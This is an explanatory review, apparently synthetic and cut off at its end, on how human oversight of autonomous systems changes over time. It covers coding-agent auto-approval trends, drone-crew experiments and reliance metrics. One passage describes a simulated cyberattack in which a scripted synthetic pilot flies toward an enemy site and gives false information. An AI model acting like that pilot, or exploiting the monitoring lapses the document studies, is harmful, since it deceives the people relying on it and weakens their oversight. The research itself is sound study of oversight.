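# Measuring how human-autonomy interaction changes over time

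## What can change in a human-autonomy team, and why one measurement is not enough

A human-autonomy team is one or more people and one or more autonomous systems that depend on each other to do a shared task. Examples include a ground crew with its drones, or a programmer with a coding agent (a program that edits files and runs commands on its own). People in such teams seldom keep working as they did in the first week. They check less or check different things, hand over tasks, and develop habits that nobody taught them. Researchers in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, have worried about such changes for decades, and usage logs from AI companies now give them far more data. The changes matter mostly for safety, because many autonomous systems rely on a person to notice when something goes wrong, and a person who can do this at first may not be able to months later.

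Suppose a software developer starts using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Under the default settings she has to approve each action by hand, and on the first day she reads every command before she agrees to it. Six months later she has turned on automatic approval for most of her work and steps in only when something looks wrong. The developer is fictional, but the pattern is common enough. Users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic, so she would have used it for about 500 hours by then. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an article in The Decoder about an Anthropic usage study, reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same study, puts the share above 40 percent for users with 750 or more sessions. Experienced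 users also interrupt the agent more, at a rate of about 9 percent compared with 5 percent for new users. We can't tell from either figure whether experienced users are watching less or only watching differently.

Suppose a researcher tests the developer once, in a one-hour session with a harmful command hidden in it. If the test is on her first day, she catches the command, and the researcher concludes that the approval step works. If it is six months later, she misses it, and the researcher cannot tell whether she would ever have caught it. Each result is correct only for the day of the test. A single session also cannot show how she changed. She may have relaxed a little every week, or she may have changed one setting on one afternoon. Anthropic raises the second possibility in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Because the default requires manual approval, part of the rise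 may come from users adjusting the product to their preferences as they get to know it. Once the setting is on, every action counts as approved even though she decided on none of them, so the approval rate no longer measures her decisions.

### What the terms mean

People do not always form a team with the machines they operate. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, contrast an autopilot with an autonomous wingman. A pilot sets heading and altitude on an autopilot much like choosing a floor in an elevator, but would be reluctant to fly a dangerous mission with a drone in place of a trusted human wingman. On their account, automation does a narrow job that someone programmed in advance, while autonomy has some authority to direct itself and can respond to situations outside its design. They concede that the distinction depends on the observer. An observer's view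 can also change over time, and a developer who has learned to predict her agent may come to treat it as a tool.

The word "team" also doesn't show how many people are involved. In *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 86 texts and found 27 about one person with an AI and 23 about several people with an AI. Of the 27 about one person, 14 still used terms such as teamwork or coordination. The number of people matters when studying change because one person can start to check less, while people in a group can also stop telling each other what they have checked.

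Reliance is what a person does with the system's output or actions, such as accepting them, approving them or leaving them unchecked. Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. A developer who distrusts her agent may still approve its changes because she has a deadline that night. Lyons and colleagues cite an experiment with a path planner for an unmanned aircraft, in which participants complied twice as often once they saw the reason for the planner's proposed route change. Their trust also stopped correlating with their compliance, so trust scores no longer predicted who would comply. Many studies nevertheless don't clearly separate the two. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies in *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* and found researchers inferring trust from acceptance, preference or satisfaction.

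Calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable it is on a given task. Suppose an agent gets 98 of 100 routine edits right but only 70 of 100 database changes. A developer who approves both without checking is poorly calibrated for database changes, even if her overall approval rate looks sensible, and each faulty change she accepts is a case of overreliance. Her calibration can also get worse without any change in her behavior, if an update makes the agent less reliable on database changes.

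Role change means a lasting shift in who does, checks or decides what, as when a programmer stops writing code and instead reviews what agents write. Some researchers treat such change as part of what a team is. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, quote a definition under which members' roles adapt throughout the collaboration, and *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* treats teaming as an active process rather than a fixed structure. An emergent practice is a regular way of working that users develop without a designer or manager prescribing it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions an automated plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was there.

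Drift is gradual change with no single starting point. For example, the developer's reading time per request might fall from twelve seconds to four over half a year, with no week standing out. The change is consequential if it alters the team's results or its ability to catch and recover from failures. Skipping formatting edits probably does neither, but skipping commands that delete files makes the team less able to catch a harmful one, even if none appears for months.

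### Bainbridge's reason to expect change

Bainbridge's paper on process plants, with examples from the flight deck, is the classic explanation of why people change once a machine takes over most of a job. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Both tasks become harder after the system has run smoothly for a long time.

Taking over manual control requires skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while novices made it oscillate around the target. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may have become a novice again, and she has to take over when something has already gone wrong and the usual actions won't work. She also lacks the current mental picture of the plant that manual operators maintain. They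 might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to build it.

Drawing on vigilance experiments, Bainbridge held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She added that operators monitor a system poorly once it has run acceptably for a long time, and that requiring them to keep a written log does not fix this, because people can copy down a reading without taking it in. The longest time span she considered covers generations of operators. Former manual operators monitored the first automated plants and brought their skills with them, but she reported a concern that later generations would not have those skills.

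In a plant that runs well, output and alarms can look the same in the tenth year as in the first while the operators' ability to rescue it declines, so measuring only output and alarms can miss the decline. The paper is five pages long, though, and contains more argument than measurement. The night-shift story concerns one plant. The half-hour limit applies to displays on which almost nothing happens, which is unlike the situation of a developer facing a stream of approval requests. Her problem is more likely habituation, a weakening response to a repeated event. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, expects habituation even to prompts that designers add to make people think, because users may learn to answer them without thinking.

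### From seconds to years

These processes run at very different speeds, and data that catch one can miss another entirely.

| Time span | What can change | Example | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to minutes | Response to a failure | A user sees a wrong command and stops the agent | Time-stamped logs, plus the exact moment of the failure |
| One session | Fatigue, habituation | Reading time per request falls during an afternoon | Logs of every decision, short questionnaires at several points |
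| Weeks | Learning | A user finds out which tasks the agent gets wrong | Logs that follow the same person, repeated questionnaires, tests with known answers |
| Months and years | Skill, roles, norms | Nobody on the team can still do the job by hand | Observation, interviews, tests without the system |

Logs are the easiest of these to get. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Moghaddam and Alipour, 2026) describes records of clicks, edits and reliance behaviour as inexpensive to collect, less intrusive on privacy and directly tied to the collaboration. But a large log may contain few sessions from each person. An analysis by Anthropic covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. That is fewer than two sessions per person on average, so the data can describe how people use the tool but not how most of them changed.

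To track changes in attitude, researchers have to question people more than once. De Jong cites a field study of logistics professionals who came to trust an AI planning system over time, although they recognised its imperfections. A single questionnaire in the first week could not have shown that change. Researchers also need an observer to find habits that nobody expected. A log from Bainbridge's plant might have recorded the switches to manual, but someone had to be there, or ask, to learn that the switches depended on where the managers were.

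Changes in skill are the hardest to see. De Jong argues that skill loss may not appear in measures of trust or reliance. A doctor who reviews an AI's suggested diagnoses can perform well session after session, and only a test without the AI shows whether she could still make the diagnosis alone. But tests can affect what they measure. Bainbridge advised against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. A planted test, which inserts a known fault into ordinary work to see whether the person catches it, presumably carries the same risk if used too often.

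### Four explanations for one moving number

Suppose the developer's approval rate has risen from 70 to 95 percent. She may have changed by learning which commands are safe or by losing interest. The system may have changed because Anthropic released a better model. The task may have changed if she moved from payment code to throwaway scripts. If the rate is an average over many users, the mix of users may have changed even though each person behaves as before.

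The published usage figures fit all of these explanations. *Measuring agent autonomy* reports that the longest runs of Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median turn stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that new models are not the whole explanation. According to The Decoder, experienced users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and continuous product improvement may all contribute. When new users are compared with 750-session users, anyone who gave up on the tool after a month is missing from the experienced group, so some of the gap between 20 and 40 percent may come from who stayed. To separate these explanations, researchers need comparisons that hold some of them fixed.

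### How long the studies last

Researchers have rarely followed human-autonomy teams for months. The best evidence of this comes from *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed all 74 studies in a 2024 meta-analysis of how people perform with AI help. The typical study had one session, no practice trials, a median of 30 task trials and no outcome feedback, so participants never learned whether they had been right. Of the ten studies that did include feedback, only three examined how people's use of the AI developed from trial to trial. The other seven reported averages, which can hide any change.

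Some of the field's pessimism about people working with AI may come from studies that omitted feedback and so gave participants no chance to learn. The original meta-analysis found that, on average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Berger and colleagues measured this gap with Hedges' g, a difference expressed in standard deviations. Where participants got AI explanations but no feedback, g was −0.31 (95 percent interval −0.48 to −0.11); where they got both, it was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). This evidence is only suggestive, because the second interval includes zero and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally.

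Other reviews offer weaker numerical evidence that few studies track change over time. Moghaddam and Alipour found that 11 of 50 works (22 percent) observed more than one episode. They chose the works to cover mechanisms rather than to represent the literature, so this share is not an estimate for the field, but it is low for a collection about adaptation. Wang and colleagues found that long-term team growth was underexplored and that studies often used participants' stated intention to keep using a system in place of evidence that a team lasts. In *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 104 studies, found that performance and trust were the most frequent subjects, and called for longitudinal work in real settings.

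Hughes and Habli encountered this problem when sorting 54 experiments, 34 of them with one human and one AI. Some papers did not specify how long the team should last, so the reviewers judged from the task whether the team would work together once or over a longer period in real life. An experiment could therefore count as long-term even if its participants used the system only once. A short study can capture a response that takes seconds, but it is poorly suited to anything in the lower half of the table above. De Jong lists exceptions, including work that tracked chess players' use of AI feedback over time and found that how they chose to use it determined whether they improved or stagnated.

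Researchers who look for change study three things: the pattern of interaction between people and the system, people's reliance on the system compared with its reliability, and roles and working practices. For each, they have to ask whether anything has changed beyond noise, what caused the change, whether it matters, and whether anyone can detect it while the team is still at work.

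## First view: change shows in the pattern of interaction

A reconnaissance drone crew might have a navigator who plans the route, a pilot who flies the drone and a photographer who takes pictures of targets on the ground. Suppose the photographer has to ask the pilot for the altitude at every target in the first mission, but by the fifth the pilot sends it before she asks. Testing either of them alone might show no change, because both could do their own jobs from the start. Nancy Cooke, Jamie Gorman, Mustafa Demir and colleagues have studied such crews in many simulator experiments. They look for changes in who communicates with whom, when, and alongside what control actions. Their theory, interactive team cognition, is that a team thinks by interacting. If they are right, a list of what each member knows will miss much of what the team can do and how it has changed.

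### The case for studying interaction

Gorman, Dunbar and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding and Modeling Teams As Dynamical Systems*, defend the theory with an experiment in which two people sit face to face and move an index finger up and down at a comfortable pace. While goggles block their view, each moves at their own speed. When the goggles clear, the two drift into moving together, although they have only been told to look at each other. They share a speed that neither prefers alone, and that a researcher could not have predicted by testing them separately. When the goggles go dark again, the two people drift apart, but not immediately.

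Teams also have to learn to do together what their members can already do alone. Adults who tied a shoelace alone showed no improvement from trial to trial, because they had already mastered it. Pairs in which each person controlled one lace with one hand needed about 20 trials to get close to their solo times. The partners' hands tended to mirror each other, and the more they synchronised, the longer the knot took.

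The best evidence for the theory comes from an experiment on training. Some teams learned one another's jobs, some followed set procedures, and some practised while researchers disturbed them, for example by cutting a communication link without warning. The teams that had learned one another's jobs ended up with the most shared knowledge, and on routine tasks they did as well as the teams that had practised under disturbance. But the teams that had practised under disturbance did better in new conditions, which is the opposite of what we would expect if shared knowledge were what lets a team adapt. I would not call this proof, because members of those teams may also have become better individually at coping with surprises, but anyone using a knowledge test to predict which teams would adapt better would have chosen the wrong ones.

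Interaction can also change with experience over a few hours. Gorman and colleagues describe drone crews that flew five 40-minute missions while software scored how closely any two of their utterances were related in meaning. In the first mission, the pattern of talk varied only from moment to moment. By the fourth, what people said depended on exchanges much further back, a pattern Gorman and colleagues call long memory. This dependence weakened in the fifth mission, when the workload rose.

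Researchers who hold this view compare a working team to a rod balanced on a hand. The hand keeps the rod upright by making small corrections that look random. Watching only the rod reveals little about how well the hand would cope with a knock. The researchers therefore introduce perturbations, disturbances such as a failed display or a lost link, and measure the relaxation time, which is how long the team takes to settle again. The pattern a team tends to settle back into is called an attractor. Disturbing a team also trains it, as the experiment with the cut links showed, so a team that has coped with a dozen injected failures can't stand in for one that has had none.

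### From 39 sensors to one number

Grimm, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical Measurement of Team Resilience*, turned these ideas into a calculation. Their simulator records 39 sensor states once a second. Nine belong to a communication layer and show who is sending a text message to whom. The researchers used the timing of these messages but not their content. Another nine belong to a vehicle layer and include speed, altitude, heading and fuel. The other 21 belong to a controls layer, which includes the pilot's flight controls, the photographer's camera settings and the navigator's route planning. The researchers call the method layered dynamics because it lets them calculate the same measure for each layer and for the whole system.

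The researchers then turn every reading into a symbol. Speed, for example, becomes one of four symbols: speeding up, slowing down, constant or in alarm. The combination of all the symbols in a given second is the system's state. Even if every sensor had only two possible symbols, there would be more than 270 billion possible states, so a crew visits only a tiny part of them. The researchers only need to know whether two seconds have the same state, and they do not try to say what any state means.

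They then count how often each state occurs within a window of 120 seconds and calculate the Shannon entropy, a measure of variety:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is each state's share of the window, and the sum covers all states in it. If four states take up 30 seconds each, every p is 0.25 and H is 2 bits. If one state takes up 84 seconds and three others take up 12 seconds each, the shares are 0.7 for the first and 0.1 for each of the others. The common state contributes about 0.36 bits and the rare ones about 0.33 bits each, so H is about 1.36 bits. A crew that stayed in one state for the whole window would score zero, and one that was in a new state every second would score about 6.9 bits. The window moves forward one second at a time, which gives a continuous curve. Grimm and colleagues interpret a rise in the curve as reorganisation.

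A second calculation measures how unusual the reorganisation is. For each point on the curve, the program finds earlier points with a similar value and predicts the next 20 seconds by averaging what the curve did after each of them. The novelty score is the gap between this prediction and what the curve actually did. It is large when entropy rises or falls in a way it has not before.

Relaxation time has three components, measured in seconds from the start of a failure. *Initial* is when the curve first leaves a 99 percent confidence interval, *peak* is when it reaches its most extreme value, and *end* is the last moment it is outside the interval. For example, after a display fails, entropy might first rise above the interval at 50 seconds, peak at 110 and last be above it at 190. The researchers interpret these three times as starting to respond, adapting and recovering.

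There are two reasons to be careful with these times. First, Grimm and colleagues calculate the confidence interval from the seconds of the failure itself. Some of those seconds will always be the most extreme, so even a crew that hardly reacts gets an initial, a peak and an end time. A threshold taken from undisturbed flight would give such a crew no times, which would be useful to know. Second, the window blurs the start. If it covers only past data, as it would have to in live use, three quarters of it still describes normal flight 30 seconds into a failure.

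### Recurrence and determinism

Entropy does not depend on order, so shuffling the 120 seconds in a window would not change H. To measure order, researchers in this group use recurrence analysis, which compares every moment in a series with every later moment and marks the pairs that match. Determinism is the share of matching pairs that belong to a repeated sequence.

Demir, McNeese and colleagues (2021), in *Exploration of Teammate Trust and Interaction Dynamics in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, explain the method with a series of 11 steps. If we take 1 to mean that a person sent a message and 0 that she did not, it reads:

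1 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0

The four ones make 6 matching pairs and the seven zeros make 21, so there are 27 matches. Some are isolated and others come in runs. For example, steps 4 to 7 and steps 8 to 11 are both 1 0 0 0, which gives four matches in a row. Runs of two or more contain 18 of the 27 matches, so determinism is 67 percent. If the four ones came first and the seven zeros followed, there would still be 27 matches and the entropy would still be about 0.95 bits, but 25 of the matches would fall in runs and determinism would rise to 93 percent.

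For a three-person crew, the researchers make one such series per member, with one entry for each minute of a 40-minute mission. Two minutes match only if the same members sent messages in both. Higher determinism means that the crew repeats its patterns of communication more often, which makes them more predictable. Minutes without messages also match each other, so a long silence raises determinism just as a well-practised routine does.

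### Crews with a synthetic pilot

In the simulator, every crew flies through a series of targets and photographs each one, communicating only by text. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (Demir, McNeese and Cooke, 2019) summarises three experiments. The one with injected failures appears to be the first of Grimm's two, when it had 20 crews. All missions lasted 40 minutes.

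| Experiment | Crews | Who played the pilot | Missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 20 | A participant; half the crews thought it was software | 5 |
| Software pilot | 30 | Software, a participant or a trained experimenter, with 10 crews each | 5 |
| Failures (Grimm's first) | 22 | An experimenter imitating the software | 10, in two sessions one or two weeks apart |
| Training (Grimm's second) | 30 | An experimenter imitating the software | 5, in one session |

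In the belief experiment, every pilot was an ordinary participant who could write freely. The only difference was what the navigator and photographer had heard about the pilot. Crews that believed the pilot was synthetic planned less, made more suggestions to it and took good photographs less efficiently. They also liked the pilot more and reported a lower workload. Their communication was more stable. In one example pair of crews, determinism was 78 percent in the crew that believed its pilot was synthetic and 46 percent in the crew that knew its pilot was human. So a belief about a teammate was enough to change the pattern of interaction, even though the teammate's abilities had not changed.

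The software-pilot experiment used a real program built on ACT-R, a system for modelling human thought. The program could fly the aircraft and exchange messages, but it understood few ambiguous messages and did not anticipate what the others needed. Crews with this pilot mostly asked for information ("pulling"), while all-human crews mostly offered it ("pushing"). Demir, McNeese and Cooke describe coordination as rigid in the software crews, unstable in crews with a randomly chosen human pilot, and metastable, meaning neither rigid nor unstable, in crews with the trained experimenter. In three example crews, determinism was 52 percent with the software pilot, 34 percent with the randomly chosen pilot and 47 percent with the experimenter. The software crews and the ordinary human crews had equally good mission scores, but both did worse than the crews with the experimenter. The software crews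 were the least efficient at the targets.

The researchers conclude that a moderate amount of predictability, or determinism, is best. This experiment can't show that, though it may be true, because the best pilot was the experimenter, who followed a script for asking the right question at the right time. Crews with a skilled coordinator would probably have done better whatever their determinism, and skilled coordination may simply produce moderate determinism in this task.

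They also conclude that one member can change how the others communicate over time, which they call entrainment. This is the paper's most important claim for measuring change, since it would mean that a passive machine gradually makes its human teammates passive. Comparing types of crew gives only indirect evidence for it. A stronger test would follow each crew's pattern mission by mission and check whether the humans moved towards the pilot's style.

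The failures experiment comes closer to that, since it followed the same crews through ten missions. From the second mission on, each mission contained an automation failure and an autonomy failure. In an automation failure, part of someone's screen went blank for five to seven minutes. For example, the photographer might lose the distance to the target and have to get it from the others. In an autonomy failure, the pilot itself malfunctioned for seven minutes. It might repeatedly ask for something it had already received, or leave for the next target before the photographer had her picture. The humans had to notice this and keep correcting it. In a simulated cyberattack near the end of the last mission, the pilot flew towards an enemy site and gave false information about it.

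Over the ten missions, the crews' scores rose, and they pushed more information and pulled less. They overcame more of the automation failures as the missions went on, but fewer of the autonomy failures. That decline could mean the crews grew lax about a teammate they had got used to, but it could also come from the type of failure. In the schedule that Grimm and colleagues published, the last three missions all used the same type of autonomy failure, in which the pilot misunderstood its instructions, while earlier missions mixed three types.

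### Does faster reorganisation go with better work?

Grimm and colleagues expected crews that reorganised faster to perform better, and they measured performance in several ways. Target efficiency starts at 1,000 points and falls with every second the aircraft spends near a target before the crew photographs it. The mission score covers all the targets as well as alarms, fuel and battery. The recovery score is the efficiency at the target after a failure minus the efficiency at the failed target. In their abstract, the researchers report that the timing and novelty of reorganisation correlated consistently with target efficiency and recovery in both experiments, and less consistently with the mission score.

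Their detailed results are more uneven. The table lists the statistically significant correlations with relaxation time. Correlations range from −1 to 1, and a negative one for efficiency or the mission score means that crews with shorter relaxation times tended to do better.

| Failure | Target efficiency | Recovery score | Mission score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Failures experiment* | | | |
| Automation | none | entropy, 0.15 | entropy, 0.15 to 0.21; novelty, −0.15 to −0.16 |
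| Autonomy | entropy, −0.24 to −0.33 | entropy, 0.20 to 0.30 | none |
| *Training experiment* | | | |
| Automation | entropy, −0.28 to −0.29 | none | none |
| Autonomy | none | none | entropy, 0.26 to 0.28; novelty, 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Both at once | novelty, −0.52 | novelty, 0.51 | entropy, −0.36 to −0.37 |
| Gradual power loss | entropy, −0.39 to −0.40 | entropy, −0.39 | none |
| Cyberattack | novelty, −0.41 to −0.43 | novelty, 0.51 to 0.52 | entropy, −0.44 to −0.53 |
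| Cut link | none | none | none |

The efficiency column supports the theory, because every significant correlation in it is negative, meaning that crews that reorganised faster got their photographs with less delay. The correlations are strongest for the most complicated failures, where one would expect coordination to matter most. Still, novelty had no significant correlation with efficiency or recovery in the failures experiment, so "consistently" describes the results for timing better than those for novelty. That experiment's clearest result, the link between fast reorganisation and efficiency during autonomy failures, did not appear in the training experiment. The relevant layer was also the vehicle layer for some failures and the communication layer for others, and Grimm and colleagues concede that no simple law connects the layer to the complexity of the failure.

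Most correlations in the recovery column are positive, and slower crews have the higher scores, which seems to contradict the theory. This happens because the score measures how much a crew's efficiency rose from the failed target to the next, so a crew that lost more at the failure had more to regain. In an example from Grimm and colleagues, one crew scored 938 at the failed target and 974 at the next, for a recovery score of 36. Another fell to 622 and then reached 935, for a score of 313. A crew that did badly at both targets would also get a low score, just like a crew that the failure barely affected. In the researchers' classification, crews that did well at both targets were the most common, and crews that did badly at both were more common than crews that fell and recovered. A correlation with the recovery score therefore means little without the two efficiency figures behind it,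 which Grimm and colleagues recommend examining.

I also doubt that the three components of relaxation time measure three stages. In nearly every row, their correlations are almost the same. For the failure that combined automation and autonomy, the correlations of initial, peak and end with efficiency were −0.522, −0.522 and −0.524. If starting, adapting and recovering were separate abilities, I would expect one of them to predict performance better than the others somewhere.

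In the training experiment, ten crews practised exchanging information promptly, ten were given a realistic picture of the pilot's limits, and ten had standard training. The researchers expected the coordination practice to strengthen the link between speed and performance for automation failures, and the realistic picture to strengthen it for autonomy failures. Instead, crews with the realistic picture showed the link for automation failures (about −0.53 for efficiency). Among crews with coordination practice, slower reorganisation of communication during automation failures went with higher mission scores (0.56 to 0.64). Training evidently affected the numbers, but nobody could have predicted the direction, which is a problem for a measure meant to show how a team has changed.

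### Better, worse or only different

We can use entropy to detect that the pattern has changed, but not to judge whether the change is good. For the developer who turned on automatic approval for her coding agent, approvals would disappear from a log of control actions and the entropy would probably fall. It would fall by the same amount whether she had started to review the finished work carefully or had stopped looking at it.

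The drone crews show the same problem. In both of Grimm's experiments, entropy was higher during failures than during normal flight, and in the failures experiment, autonomy failures raised it more than automation failures did. This is good evidence that entropy responds to disturbance. But the researchers had also predicted that it would rise more in better crews, and in both experiments it rose by similar amounts in weak, middling and strong crews.

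They reply with the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's principle that a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it has to handle. All crews faced the same failures, so they argue that all needed about the same variety and the good ones differed in how quickly they produced it. I find this plausible, and the efficiency results fit it. But the explanation came after the prediction had failed, and it makes the amount of entropy useless for telling good crews from bad ones. That leaves only timing, which has to be measured from the known start of a disturbance, and drift has no known start.

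Even the direction of the change depends on what one measures. Stevens and Galloway (2017), in *Are Neurodynamic Organizations A Fundamental Property of Teamwork?*, calculated entropy from the electrical brain activity of team members. They sorted each person's signal into low, average or high, which gives 27 combinations for three people, and tracked how the mix of combinations varied. In their data, entropy is lower when a team runs into trouble. They suggest that surprised people make themselves more predictable to each other while they sort the problem out. In Grimm's data, entropy is higher when a team is in trouble. Both results may be right, because Stevens and Galloway measured brain signals and Grimm measured control actions. A rise in entropy therefore has no fixed meaning outside a particular set of sensors, and a researcher who sets up the measure for, say, coding agents would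 first have to find out which way it moves when a team is in trouble.

Determinism has similar difficulties. Demir and colleagues analysed the recurrence measures of 22 crews from the failures experiment and found that longer repeated patterns went with more recoveries from autonomy failures and fewer from automation failures. This makes sense, because crews have to give a pilot that misunderstands the same correction over and over, while a blank screen means someone has to start talking to people they don't usually talk to. So we can't call a stable pattern good or bad without knowing what has gone wrong. The numbers also seem sensitive to how researchers calculate them. In the 2021 paper by Demir and colleagues, a crew that overcame every failure in the last mission had determinism of 56 percent, and a weaker crew had 51 percent. The 2019 paper by Demir, McNeese and Cooke shows the reverse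 order for the last mission, with 48 percent for a strong crew and 54 percent for a weak one. The two papers describe the weak crew in nearly identical terms, down to a navigator who took no part in the autonomy failure, and they may well be the same people.

Critics have also objected that these measures contain no mechanism. Psychologists want to know what happened to someone's attention or memory, and a power law or an entropy curve does not show that. Gorman and colleagues reply that this objection wrongly assumes the explanation has to be inside a person. On their account, the formation of an attractor or the synchronising of two people *is* a mechanism, and individual skills only take effect through it. They do concede that, in practice, it is hard to tell an individual what to do differently to change a pattern that only exists across the team. Measurement has the same difficulty,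 since a changed pattern does not show whose habits changed, or whether anybody's did. Grimm and colleagues suggest removing one member or one layer from the data at a time and checking whether the effect survives, which would at least narrow down where the change came from.

### A human pilot, few crews and short studies

In Grimm's two experiments the autonomous pilot was a person in another room, a setup that human factors researchers call a Wizard of Oz study. The participants believed they were working with software, and the belief experiment suggests that this belief alone produces some of the effects of a real machine. The researchers used a person because they needed a pilot that failed on schedule and in the same way for every crew. They modelled its behavior on the real ACT-R pilot, including its limited language. The software-pilot experiment, which used the real program, also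 found rigid coordination, so the use of a human stand-in does little to weaken the finding that crews with a synthetic pilot communicate differently. It is a bigger problem for relaxation time, which Grimm's experiments tested only with the stand-in. Today's agents are also much better with language than the one the experimenter was imitating, and a crew would not need a cheat sheet to talk to them.

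The small number of crews is a more serious problem. The correlation of −0.52 between novelty and efficiency, one of the largest in the efficiency column, comes from about 23 crews. Its 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.77 to −0.14, so the link could be very strong or weak. The failures experiment has samples of around 140 autonomy failures, but they come from only 22 crews. Failures from the same crew are not independent, because a slow crew tends to be slow every time. Demir and colleagues state that they assumed independence anyway, and Grimm and colleagues seem to have done the same, so their p-values are probably too small.

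The failures experiment alone involved 192 correlations, of which about 10 would reach the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. By my count, 32 reached it, though the three components of relaxation time are so closely correlated that these represent fewer than 32 separate findings. Grimm and colleagues defend not correcting for the number of tests. They argue that a correction would have lowered the threshold to 0.00026 and hidden real effects, and that effect sizes replicate better than p-values, so they concentrated on correlations above 0.3. They also admit that the number of tests makes the results hard to interpret cleanly, and they propose simpler experiments with fewer layers and failures. I think a better remedy would be to name one layer, one component and one outcome in advance, and to test only those on new crews.

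The main limitation for studying change over months is that the crews in the failures experiment flew for less than seven hours in total, in two sessions. Demir and colleagues found that participants' trust in the pilot fell between the sessions, but the recurrence measures did not change. They suggest that the crews got used to failures quickly, because the failures occurred at the same rate from the second mission on, and then had no reason to change further.

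A simpler explanation may be that the measure missed the change. In what appears to be the same experiment, crews had learned to offer information instead of asking for it. The series recorded only whether each person sent a message in a given minute, so "What altitude do you need?" and "You need 3,000 feet" both counted as a 1. If it was the same experiment, interaction did change, as the theory predicts, and the fault lies in the measure, which recorded the timing of messages but not their content. Counting questions and offers would fix it.

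Proponents can cite comparisons of novice and experienced teams as evidence about longer periods. Gorman and colleagues report that an experienced surgical team's conversation had a longer memory than a novice team's, and Stevens and Galloway found fewer and smaller reorganisations in experienced military and healthcare teams than in junior ones. These results fit the idea that interaction settles as a team matures. But the surgical comparison involves only two teams, and none of these studies followed a junior team as it became experienced. Experienced teams may differ from novice ones because of what they learned together, or because teams that coordinated poorly had already broken up.

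## Second view: change shows in reliance compared with the system's reliability

An entropy curve can show that a team works differently, but not whether it now lets more mistakes through. Researchers who study trust and reliance try to count those mistakes. They think a change in reliance can be judged good or bad only by comparing it with how often the system is right. If a coding agent never makes mistakes, a developer loses nothing by approving every change, and rereading every line wastes time. If the agent is wrong half the time, rereading every line is sensible.

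The idea comes from research on industrial and aviation automation. In 1992, John Lee and Neville Moray modelled how operators' trust in automatic controls rose and fell with experience. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997) distinguished misuse (relying on automation too much) from disuse (neglecting automation that would have helped). Lee and Katrina See (2004) then made appropriate reliance, rather than maximum trust, the goal of design. Researchers on AI advice adopted this goal later. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI-assisted decision making, earlier studies tried to maximise how much people followed the advice, and the focus shifted as imperfect AI advisers came into wider use.

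The main advantage of comparing reliance with reliability is that researchers can distinguish improvement from decline. This view also gives them a reason not to rely on questionnaires alone, because people's ratings predict their behavior poorly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who rated themselves as more reliant on an AI system followed its recommendations more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often people followed the recommendations.

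### Counting right and wrong acceptances

Three rates are enough to start with:

Acceptance rate = outputs accepted / all outputs

Overreliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

Underreliance = right outputs rejected / all right outputs

Suppose a claims handler must pay or refuse each of 100 insurance claims, and a system recommends which to do. The first column of the table shows his results when he starts. The other two show his results a year later, one if the system has stayed the same and the other if it has improved.

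| | At first | Later, same system | Later, better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 80 | 80 | 95 |
| Right outputs accepted | 76 | 78 | 93 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 14 | 19 | 4 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 97% | 97% |
| Overreliance | 70% | 95% | 80% |
| Underreliance | 5% | 2.5% | 2.1% |

The acceptance rate rises from 90 to 97 percent in both cases, so a manager who sees only that rate can't tell that 19 errors get through with the old system and 4 with the better one.

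The overreliance rate can also mislead. With the better system it rises from 70 to 80 percent, while the number of errors that get through falls from 14 to 4. A study of change needs both figures, because the rate measures how well the handler catches errors and the count measures how many the insurer is left with. The rate also becomes harder to measure as systems improve, because there are fewer errors to calculate it from. When four of only five errors get through, the 95 percent interval runs from about 28 to 99 percent, which is too wide to tell whether the handler has become less careful.

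Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, note that researchers have not agreed on a standard acceptance rate, and they list several signs of excessive reliance. One is an acceptance rate above the system's accuracy, which the handler shows in all three columns. Another is accepting wrong outputs more often than right ones, which he never does, even when he accepts 19 of 20 errors. Neither sign is much use alone. A handler who accepted 80 of 100 recommendations at random from a system that is right 80 percent of the time would show neither, although he would accept about 16 of the 20 errors.

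Scoring responses to right and wrong advice separately can change how a result is interpreted. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference well within chance. According to the paper, the explanations did not help people tell good advice from bad. When most advice is right, people can raise their overall score without better judgement by accepting more of it.

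### What the person would have decided alone

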